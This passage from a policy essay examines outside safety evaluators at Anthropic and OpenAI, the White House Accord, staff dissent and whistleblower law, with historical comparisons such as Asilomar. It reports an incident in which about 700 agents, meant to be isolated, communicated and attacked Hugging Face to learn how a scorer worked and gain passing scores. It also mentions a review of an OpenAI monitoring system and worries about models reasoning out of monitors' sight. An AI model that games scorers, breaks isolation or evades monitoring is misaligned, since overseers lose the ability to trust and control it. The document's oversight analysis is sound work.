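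| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Duration | Unclear | Four months | Unclear | Two assessments of unclear length | Unclear |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or, as a rule, model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | The internal workings of models | Model versions, test records and monitoring records from one training run | OpenAI's alignment tests; further access unclear |
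| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about whether models undermine human control | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, then a planned test of monitoring | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, which METR can criticise in public | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
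| Right to publish | Yes, with no veto for Anthropic | Two reports, with limits on what staff say | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI | Yes, after redaction | Yes, after redaction |
| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who pays | METR takes no payment | Unclear | Unclear | METR takes no payment | Unclear |

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though it does accept free access to models. It can afford this policy because donors support it, and in August 2026 it reported commitments of around $71 million in six months. Few evaluators could do the same without similar support.

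#### Where rivalry shows in the terms

Anthropic comes close to what Amodei promised. Competition shows most clearly in Anthropic's rule on model architecture, the design of the network itself. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. The concern was realistic, since METR signed with OpenAI a month later. METR keeps its Anthropic team's work separate even from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

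The exclusion may do little harm for many questions. An evaluator can learn from test results and incident reports whether a model deletes files without permission. But architecture could matter a great deal if a new design let a model reason without writing its steps in readable text, because the model would then be harder to monitor. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it, which leaves the company to decide when the evaluator needs them.

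Anthropic also has reasons for secrecy unrelated to competition. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports the company's argument that some details of its safety work would help people who want to misuse AI.

Access at OpenAI is narrower. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can examine only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information to protect its intellectual property, and it selects which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

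Critics said these terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). In the same report, Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, accused the company of quietly abandoning an "overpromise". Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but agreed that it did not meet Altman's promise.

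OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees the company has not already approved and can request official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors had deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

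Both accounts can be true. Access to training records and unreleased models is valuable, and outsiders rarely get it. But an employee can usually talk to colleagues whom the company has not selected, so "employee-like" poorly describes what OpenAI agreed to. Apollo seems to share this view. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo considers employee-level access necessary for a truly independent evaluation, and Apollo itself called the pilot a first step.

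Apollo may learn more by testing four specific claims than by trying to read everything, provided that OpenAI did not steer it away from the claims most likely to fail. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people at Anthropic would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Krell sells security services, so he has an interest in larger audits, but his concern is reasonable, because six people working for four months provide 24 months of labour to examine a company that runs thousands of experiments.

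OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. The arrangement may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should know more about what Goodfire can publish before counting it as an independent check.

Competition alone cannot explain why Anthropic granted more than OpenAI, because the two companies compete in the same market and METR works with both. Their managers' attitudes and legal problems may also have played a part. ITPro reported that California had sued OpenAI the same week, alleging that the company put growth ahead of safety and citing 80 incidents. A company that expects to defend itself in court has a reason to control what employees tell outsiders, whatever its rivals do.

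The announced terms do not give any of the evaluators the power to delay a release. Embedding reviewers in a company gives them better information and can involve them before a decision, but managers can still go ahead after hearing the result.

### The dispute over publication

The right to publish was in doubt until shortly before Anthropic's announcement. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, more than three weeks after Amodei had called for publication without it. The companies feared that evaluators would carry proprietary information to rivals. One of the two people said the parties had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

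A third person, who knew of earlier dealings with the companies, explained that such talks are difficult because the information a reader needs to judge a model's risk can be the same information a company considers crucial intellectual property. For example, if a company disclosed how much computing power it used in training, the public could learn how quickly a dangerous ability is likely to improve, but a competitor could also learn how the company achieved its results.

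Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, while it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

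These replies are compatible with much of the report. A right to approve new evaluators' work is editorial control, even if Anthropic intends it to be temporary. A company that cannot reject an evaluator's report may still be able to remove the evidence that makes it convincing. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

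The evaluator METR made its own demands on 14 October, proposing that developers allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had already signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October almost completely met METR's demand for openness about redactions, because METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the missing text.

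By 8 October, according to one of Reuters' sources, the talks with Anthropic had begun to shift, and a week later the company gave up any veto over METR. Competition from its rivals had not eased in that time, so rivalry may explain why Anthropic wanted control over publication, but it did not force the company to insist on it. Public promises, a press report and evaluators who could refuse to take part may all have contributed to the change. Reuters' sources were anonymous and may have had a stake in the talks, so it is hard to know which mattered most.

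### How the Hugging Face report was edited

OpenAI had already asked outsiders to study the most serious incident of the year, an attack on Hugging Face by its agents (AI models that carry out tasks by themselves). In late July, it invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, to examine how the attack came about. They concluded in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack, which seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could get passing scores on tasks they could not complete.

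The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI could have refused to let them return, which would have weakened the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators did not examine earlier incidents during training, how OpenAI conducted its own inquiry, or its plans to prevent another attack. METR considers a much broader investigation necessary after a serious incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

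OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' raw reasoning, the text a model writes as it works through a task. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 such quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. Rivals could use raw reasoning to train their own models, so this is a plausible case of competition limiting what the public can see. The loss was probably small, because a paraphrase can convey what an agent was trying to do, though readers have to trust the investigators to paraphrase accurately.

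The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They said that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. In a footnote, they acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, although they stood by their findings.

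They deserve credit for disclosing this, and it reveals a weakness that better redaction rules would not fix. If an evaluator softens a sentence to keep a company's goodwill, readers will see no redaction. This pressure does not depend on competition, since a company without rivals could also refuse to invite the evaluator back. Having several developers might even help, because an evaluator excluded by one company could still work with the others, unless they too preferred someone less critical.

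METR made similar compromises when it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together earlier in the year. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), none of the four had a right to approve the final report, but any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its non-public information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on safety or capability. That probably made it easier for rivals to take part, but it left customers without the comparison they would need to reward the safest company.

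A trial at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August had even stricter terms. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood looked for weaknesses in the company's monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public received a broad summary. The researchers could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expected more openness in future evaluations.

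An evaluator that depends on a company can still criticize it. In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risks of automated AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Among other problems, METR thought that a staff survey Anthropic relied on was too small and crude to provide much evidence about the overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access than any other evaluator. This is only one case, but it counts against the idea that a critical evaluator will necessarily lose access.

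### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes four measures that the companies promised to take:

- Set up "robust internal controls" to monitor what their models can do and how they behave.
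- Give an internal team the authority to make sure that the company applies these controls.
- Have an outside auditor assess whether the company has done both.
- Assign an independent committee of the board to oversee the team and study the auditor's reports.

The Accord sets no deadlines or penalties and, as Reuters pointed out, doesn't specify how the outside reviews should work. It also asks for less than Amodei and Altman had promised two weeks earlier. The auditor assesses a company's controls and reports to its board, but none of the four measures commits companies to publishing the results. A company could therefore comply by hiring a firm of its own choice to conduct a confidential audit. The Cato Institute sees letting companies choose their auditors as an advantage because it avoids government licensing of auditors, while experts who spoke to Reuters saw it as a threat to independence.

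The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", may have some legal force. The Cato Institute reports an argument that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, could punish signatories that break their public promises, even though no law required them to make those promises. Companies may not legally deceive consumers, and a company that advertises an outside audit and never holds one may be deceiving them.

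The argument works best for promises that someone can check. It would be hard to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", or that it was late in keeping a promise with no deadline. Altman's promise of "employee-like access" would be easier to check. But if the commission enforced such promises strictly, companies would have a reason to make vaguer ones, because the company with the most specific promises would face the greatest legal risk.

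The Cato Institute raises two further problems. A new developer that never signed the Accord would not have broken any promise, although courts might eventually hold it to the same standard, as with other voluntary safeguards. The Accord also does not define the government's powers, so officials could use it to punish companies they dislike.

By December, two of the six signatories had taken visible steps. Anthropic had let in METR's team, which also fulfilled Amodei's earlier pledge. OpenAI had signed its four assessors and stated that their work supported its commitments under the Accord. ITPro took this as an admission that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act, but OpenAI did not say so in the quoted statement, and Altman had promised embedded evaluators before the Accord existed. It is less clear what Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had done. Google and Meta had cooperated with METR's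 joint assessment in early 2026, but that was several months before they signed the Accord, so the Accord cannot explain it.

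## Professional norms and the freedom of staff to object

Evaluators who work inside a company depend on its employees to tell them where to look. Employees can also restrain the company when its review body fails to. They can refuse to do work they object to, report it to managers or the authorities, tell the public, or resign.

A shared professional norm makes refusal more effective. When one engineer refuses work because of a private objection, the company can give it to a colleague. But if engineers expect one another to refuse such work, the colleague will probably refuse too, and so may anyone the company tries to hire. Refusal can then stop a project even if managers are free to ignore a review panel's advice, because they still need people willing to build the product.

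In 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it dropped that pledge in February 2025 and announced a classified contract with the Pentagon in April 2026. *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* (HR NEWS) describes how Sofia Liguori, an engineer at Google DeepMind in London, stopped work the day after that announcement, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October after concluding that petitions were not enough and that staff should have gone on strike.

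### What doctors and engineers can rely on

In the United States, a state medical board can suspend or revoke a doctor's licence. A doctor who is ordered to give an unsafe treatment can therefore refuse to protect her career as well as for reasons of conscience, and any replacement her manager finds would face the same risk.

Engineers have some protection when they object to unsafe work. American law requires a licensed engineer to approve the plans for many structures that the public uses. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers puts public safety first and tells engineers to notify their employer and the appropriate authorities if someone overrules their judgment and lives are in danger. But most states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers from licensing. In 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching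 Challenger in cold weather. Their managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died when the shuttle broke apart after launch.

| In the United States | Medicine | Engineering | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Required to practise | Required to approve many public works, with wide exemptions for manufacturers' staff | None |
| Disciplinary body | State medical boards | State boards, for licensed engineers | None for the whole occupation |
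| Binding code | Standards that the boards enforce | Rules that the boards enforce on licensed engineers | Voluntary codes, and the rules of each employer or conference |
| Protection for those who object | Patient-safety laws in many states | Special laws in some industries, such as aviation and nuclear power | A California law on the most advanced models, and general employment law |

The Association for Computing Machinery has a code of ethics and can expel members who break it, but researchers do not need to be members to get a job. Programmers have also shown little interest in licensing. The organisation that writes American engineering exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and withdrew it in 2019, after fewer than 100 people had taken it.

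Licensing might not suit AI research. A medical board can punish a doctor for bad practice because doctors largely agree on what bad practice is. AI researchers disagree about whether the main dangers are real, so a board could end up enforcing the opinions of whoever controlled it.

### The biologists' moratorium

Biologists in the 1970s restrained themselves without a licensing board. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some feared it could create dangerous microbes. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria.

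The signatories included some of the few people able to do this work, and they promised to stop doing it themselves. Berg, the moratorium's main organiser, later recalled that laboratories universally observed it. Nobody inspected them, but no serious breach has come to light.

In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the experiments under precautions that matched the estimated danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They continued to postpone the most dangerous work. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into rules for the research it funded. Scientists who broke the rules could now lose grants, so the norm depended on voluntary compliance for only about two years.

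The field had attracted little commercial interest. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, but Herbert Boyer, who had signed the letter, did not co-found the biotechnology company Genentech until 1976. The NIH rules did not bind companies, which promised to follow them voluntarily. Congress considered bills to extend the rules to industry but passed none.

The rules came under strain in 1977, when several groups were competing to produce insulin in bacteria, which promised both scientific fame and a large market. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified carrier, and no harm followed. This is only one breach, and fame may have mattered more than money, but it is what we would expect if premise 2 is true.

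Berg doubted that others could repeat Asilomar in a commercial field. In *Nature* in 2008, he advised publicly funded scientists to act early, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated the research. Companies already dominate the most advanced AI research. Asilomar is good evidence that a norm can hold without a law, but the field was small, the delay was short and the experiments were easy to identify. The physicists who tried to keep nuclear research secret in 1939 and 1940 had a harder task, because they feared a rival state. The principle against corner-cutting that Conn quoted in 2017 came from an AI conference at the same site, but it did not call for anyone to stop an experiment.

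### Conference rules for AI papers

AI researchers developed their own norm for publication. In 2020, the NeurIPS conference required every paper to have a statement of its broader impact, including possible harms. Ethics reviewers examined papers that technical reviewers had flagged, a tiny fraction of the more than 9,000 submissions.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examined a sample of 300 broader impact statements and found large differences in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they acknowledged. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst and colleagues, 2022) collected the statements from all the accepted papers and concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion. Both studies examined what authors wrote, so neither can establish whether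 the requirement led anyone to change a project.

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that covers societal impact and topics such as reproducibility. By 2025, the conference rejected papers without a checklist, but authors could answer "no" to a question if they justified the answer. Ethics reviewers still examined flagged papers.

A conference can enforce a norm because researchers want it to accept their papers. It has no such power over work that a company never submits, and the leading developers now keep many details of their best models secret, partly to protect them from rivals. Competition can therefore weaken this kind of review without anyone breaking its rules.

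### Ethics staff and the launch schedule

Specialists within companies are often responsible for upholding ethical norms. Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed around two dozen technology workers whose jobs included bringing AI ethics into product development. They described a gap between what companies' policies promised and what the companies did.

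Product launches were the main obstacle. Teams organised their work around launch dates, so an ethics worker who raised a problem was asking colleagues to delay a launch. Companies also rewarded measurable progress, and the benefits of ethics work are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the personal relationships that ethics workers relied on to persuade product teams.

Ali and colleagues found that workers who raised problems did so at personal risk, especially those from marginalised backgrounds. A doctor can lose her licence for going along with a harmful order, whereas an ethics worker at a technology company seldom risks her career by staying silent.

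The sample was small, and the researchers did not compare these companies with others that had no rivals. A monopolist may also reward people for launching on time. The study therefore supports premise 3 better than premise 2, since it explains how a company can weaken its review without formally overruling anyone.

### A joint letter from rival companies' staff

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of competing developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that AI could soon automate AI research and accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to control the resulting systems, and that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to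 control the pace of progress.

One version of the statement had 1,171 signatures, and the programmer Simon Willison cites 1,324. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders among the signatories, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement.

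The signatories agreed on little beyond the request. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately controlling the pace would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

Berg and his colleagues had stopped their own experiments, whereas the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the ability to slow down later, and the statement did not commit them to refuse any work. Signing probably had few downsides for them, because their employers largely agreed. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic responded favourably, while Meta declined to comment.

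The letter may still have been useful. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, signed it to help establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. This matters if companies race partly because each is sure that the others will. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had signed a similar letter earlier in the year, when they believed the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to abandon ethical limits on military use, but Google signed its classified contract anyway. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their view that officials were trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in".

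The July letter is better evidence for premise 2 than a chief executive's complaint about rivals, because many of the signatories do not run companies and have less need to excuse their decisions. But many probably own shares in their employers, and they wrote about the pace of development in general, without claiming that competition had weakened any particular review.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

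Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research. In their letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three credited Wang with coining the term "pacing", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

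The researchers believe that OpenAI dismissed them because of their safety work. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and did not specify what he had said or when. The Indian Express (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and he believed these warnings were the real reason for his dismissal. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to the joint letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email, and that she had once needed access to the inbox for work and had been unable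 to get the IT department to remove her access.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company told NPR that they had done so more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. Its public statement on 9 October referred to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas, and agreed with their recommendations on outside assessors and monitoring. It gave no further details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

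OpenAI has not published the policies or said what information the researchers mishandled. METR declined to comment. The Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), carried by ABC News, could not establish more specific reasons. No independent finding appears to have emerged by December. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to see the evidence from OpenAI's investigation and know how the company had treated other employees who did the same things.

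Later events are relevant to only one of the researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, although critics found the access granted to METR's assessors too narrow. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI does not resolve the question either, because its allegations concern the company's culture in general. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

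The case bears on premise 3 whichever account is right. Researchers who work with outside evaluators make peer oversight possible, but they also handle information that rivals want, which makes them the most exposed to accusations of leaking. If the rules are unclear, or colleagues only think they are, the safest course is to tell evaluators less. The three researchers wrote that former colleagues had already become afraid to speak. OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research may add to this caution. Boise State Public Radio reported that if an employee approaches Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must involve the company before they can have a substantive conversation.

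### Can dissenters move to a rival?

AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, which could protect staff who object. Someone who loses a job by speaking out should be able to find another quickly, and a company that treats its safety staff badly should lose them to rivals. California, where many of these companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

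Staff who object to a company's priorities can leave for a competitor. In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on preventing long-term disasters from advanced AI, and publicly criticised the company for investing too little in such work. He joined Anthropic within weeks. Staff can also threaten to leave together. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to move to Microsoft after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he was back within days.

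But this second case is awkward for supporters of voluntary review, because employees used their bargaining power to reverse a decision by the body that was supposed to oversee the company. The Japan Times (2023) reports that the board's grievances included concern about selling advances before understanding their consequences. The employees may have been right, since the board explained itself badly. Still, strong demand for staff gives them power to push for whatever they want, which may be a faster launch or a higher share price.

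A new job also doesn't replace everything a dissenter may lose. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). A competitor might match his salary, but it would have little reason to compensate him for shares he lost by criticising an AI company, since he could criticise it next. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. VCPOST's *Former OpenAI Workers Issue Stark Warning* (2024) reports that the company announced it would remove both the ban on criticism and the provisions for taking back shares.

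In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking developers to stop using agreements that silence criticism about risk. Six signed anonymously, according to The Hill. The problem persisted in 2026. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes contracts at Google DeepMind in Britain that forbid staff ever to criticise the company. After Liguori and another departing researcher publicised the clause in October, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who leave. Google then removed the lifetime restriction for new employees but did not amend existing contracts.

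Leaving also removes a critic from where decisions are made. OpenAI disbanded Leike's team after he and its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, resigned, although Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that the company said it was redistributing the team's work. If careful researchers keep moving from one company to another, the company they leave becomes less careful and the one they join becomes more so. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's caution matters, so this helps the public if the company they join wins and harms it if the company they left wins.

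Being able to change employers is least useful to staff who object to something that every leading developer does. A researcher who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast, for example, cannot solve the problem by joining a competitor. Ethics staff also probably have fewer offers than engineers who can improve a model. Demand for skilled staff therefore protects some dissenters' incomes but does little to protect ethical review at the firms they leave.

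### Which whistleblower laws apply

The United States has no general federal law protecting private-sector whistleblowers. Sayidali and colleagues, who support a new law for AI workers, explain that existing protections usually cover only reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing. Many of the most serious AI risks are not illegal, so an employee who had warned the government in June that OpenAI's models might escape their test environment could not have been sure of protection. Most state laws have the same gap, although New York's is broader.

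California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. The law defines catastrophic as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It also protects these employees when they report that a developer has violated SB 53. It does not protect conversations with a non-profit evaluator such as METR, so it would probably not have helped Korbak or Balesni even if their account is correct.

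In Britain, the Employment Rights Act voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as a report of a crime or a danger to health and safety. Google DeepMind's clause is therefore probably unenforceable against such reports. But one employee told The Washington Post that the clause could still intimidate people. A researcher who is unsure whether a warning about a future model counts as a protected disclosure may well keep quiet. The European Union's general whistleblower rules were due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026.

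Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill part of the American gap by protecting current staff, former employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even when nobody has broken a law. Grassley tried to speed the bill's passage in September, but Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that it was still pending on 5 November. He and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which the Senate had not begun debating by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

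Even under a broad law, employees would have to prove why they lost their jobs. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She denies this, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. These laws also mainly protect people who report a danger. They give AI researchers no general right to refuse the work, as the Google employees threatened to do over Project Maven.

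## National prestige and rivalry between states

Commercial rivals can put pressure on a developer by taking its customers or staff. The customer for Project Maven was a government, which can also fund a developer's research, shield it from critics, order it to supply a product, or bar it from public contracts. Because a government writes the rules, it can declare ethical review unnecessary or make it compulsory.

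Rivalry between states can weaken voluntary review in four ways. National pride can silence critics, secrecy can shut reviewers out, a government customer can demand fewer limits, and anyone who wants to move faster can argue that restraint helps a foreign power. These problems have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the others.

### Hwang Woo-suk and national pride

In February 2004, Hwang Woo-suk of Seoul National University falsely reported in the journal *Science* that his team had cloned a human embryo and grown stem cells from it. In May 2005, he falsely reported 11 more lines of stem cells, each genetically matched to a patient, which raised hopes that doctors could grow replacement tissue.

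The South Korean government named Hwang the country's first "Supreme Scientist", gave him research money and bodyguards, and issued a stamp that showed a man rising from a wheelchair. President Roh Moo-hyun attended the opening of Hwang's international stem cell centre in October 2005. Roh's science adviser, Park Ky-young, was a co-author of the 2004 paper, so the official best placed to warn the president about the research had a stake in it.

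The research needed fresh human eggs, which a woman can donate only after hormone injections and a procedure that carries some risk. A hospital review board had approved collecting eggs for the first study. In May 2004, *Nature* reported that a doctoral student in Hwang's laboratory said she had donated some of her own eggs. This was a serious problem because a student cannot easily refuse her supervisor. She then withdrew the statement, Hwang denied it, and the work continued.

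In November 2005, Hwang's American co-author, Gerald Schatten, ended their collaboration over how the eggs had been obtained. A hospital director then admitted paying donors, and Hwang admitted that two junior researchers had donated eggs. The health ministry still announced that the researchers' donations had broken neither the law nor ethical guidelines. It relied on a report from a review board at Hwang's own university.

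The public mostly sided with Hwang. When the broadcaster MBC aired a critical programme that month, almost all the programme's advertisers withdrew, and hundreds of women offered to donate eggs. MBC then had to apologise because its reporters had put improper pressure on a witness, which made it even harder to question the science.

People with no official role in reviewing the work exposed the fraud. A former member of Hwang's team contacted MBC in mid-2005, and in December anonymous contributors to a website for Korean biologists pointed out that the 2005 paper used copies of the same photographs for supposedly different cells. The university opened an inquiry and concluded in January 2006 that Hwang's team had fabricated the data in both papers. The inquiry also found that the team had received 2,061 eggs from 129 women over three years, although the papers mentioned only 427. Hwang had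 given female staff forms to volunteer as donors and had gone with one junior researcher to the hospital.

The university's inquiry examined the data and the eggs and did not try to measure the effect of national pride. South Korea's National Bioethics Committee criticised the review boards for poor supervision. The policy researchers Herbert Gottweis and Robert Triendl described the affair in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2006 as a failure of South Korean policy as well as one man's fraud.

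National pride is a good explanation for the advertisers' withdrawal and probably for the ministry's haste in clearing Hwang, but it cannot explain why the referees of an American journal accepted the papers. Hwang also had the ordinary motives of fame and money, and scientists commit fraud in countries where their work gets little attention. The case therefore supports only the conclusion that a country's investment in a scientist's success makes it risky to criticise him and tempting for officials to accept a friendly review.

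### How fission research became secret

Physicists learned in January 1939 that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, saw that if each split released further neutrons, a chain reaction might power a bomb, and he feared that Germany would build one. In February, he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to propose that physicists withhold results on chain reactions. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, both at Columbia University, asked the *Physical Review* to delay their own papers, and several British physicists were willing to help.

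Joliot-Curie's team published anyway, in March and April. Joliot-Curie thought the proposal had come too late because the American press had already reported related work, and his team had reason to fear losing credit for the discovery. The Columbia physicists then released their papers too. Two days after the April paper appeared in *Nature*, the German chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to their country's military about the possibility of nuclear explosives.

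The effort succeeded in 1940, after the war had begun. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded American journals to send papers on uranium to a committee, which advised them on what to hold back. Authors could still get credit, because a journal could record when it had received a paper and print it after the war. Glenn Seaborg's papers on plutonium, submitted in 1941, appeared in 1946. The scheme was voluntary, but it did not need every laboratory in the world to agree, because a few editors controlled what American physicists published. But in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading physicists had stopped publishing on fission and warned Stalin.

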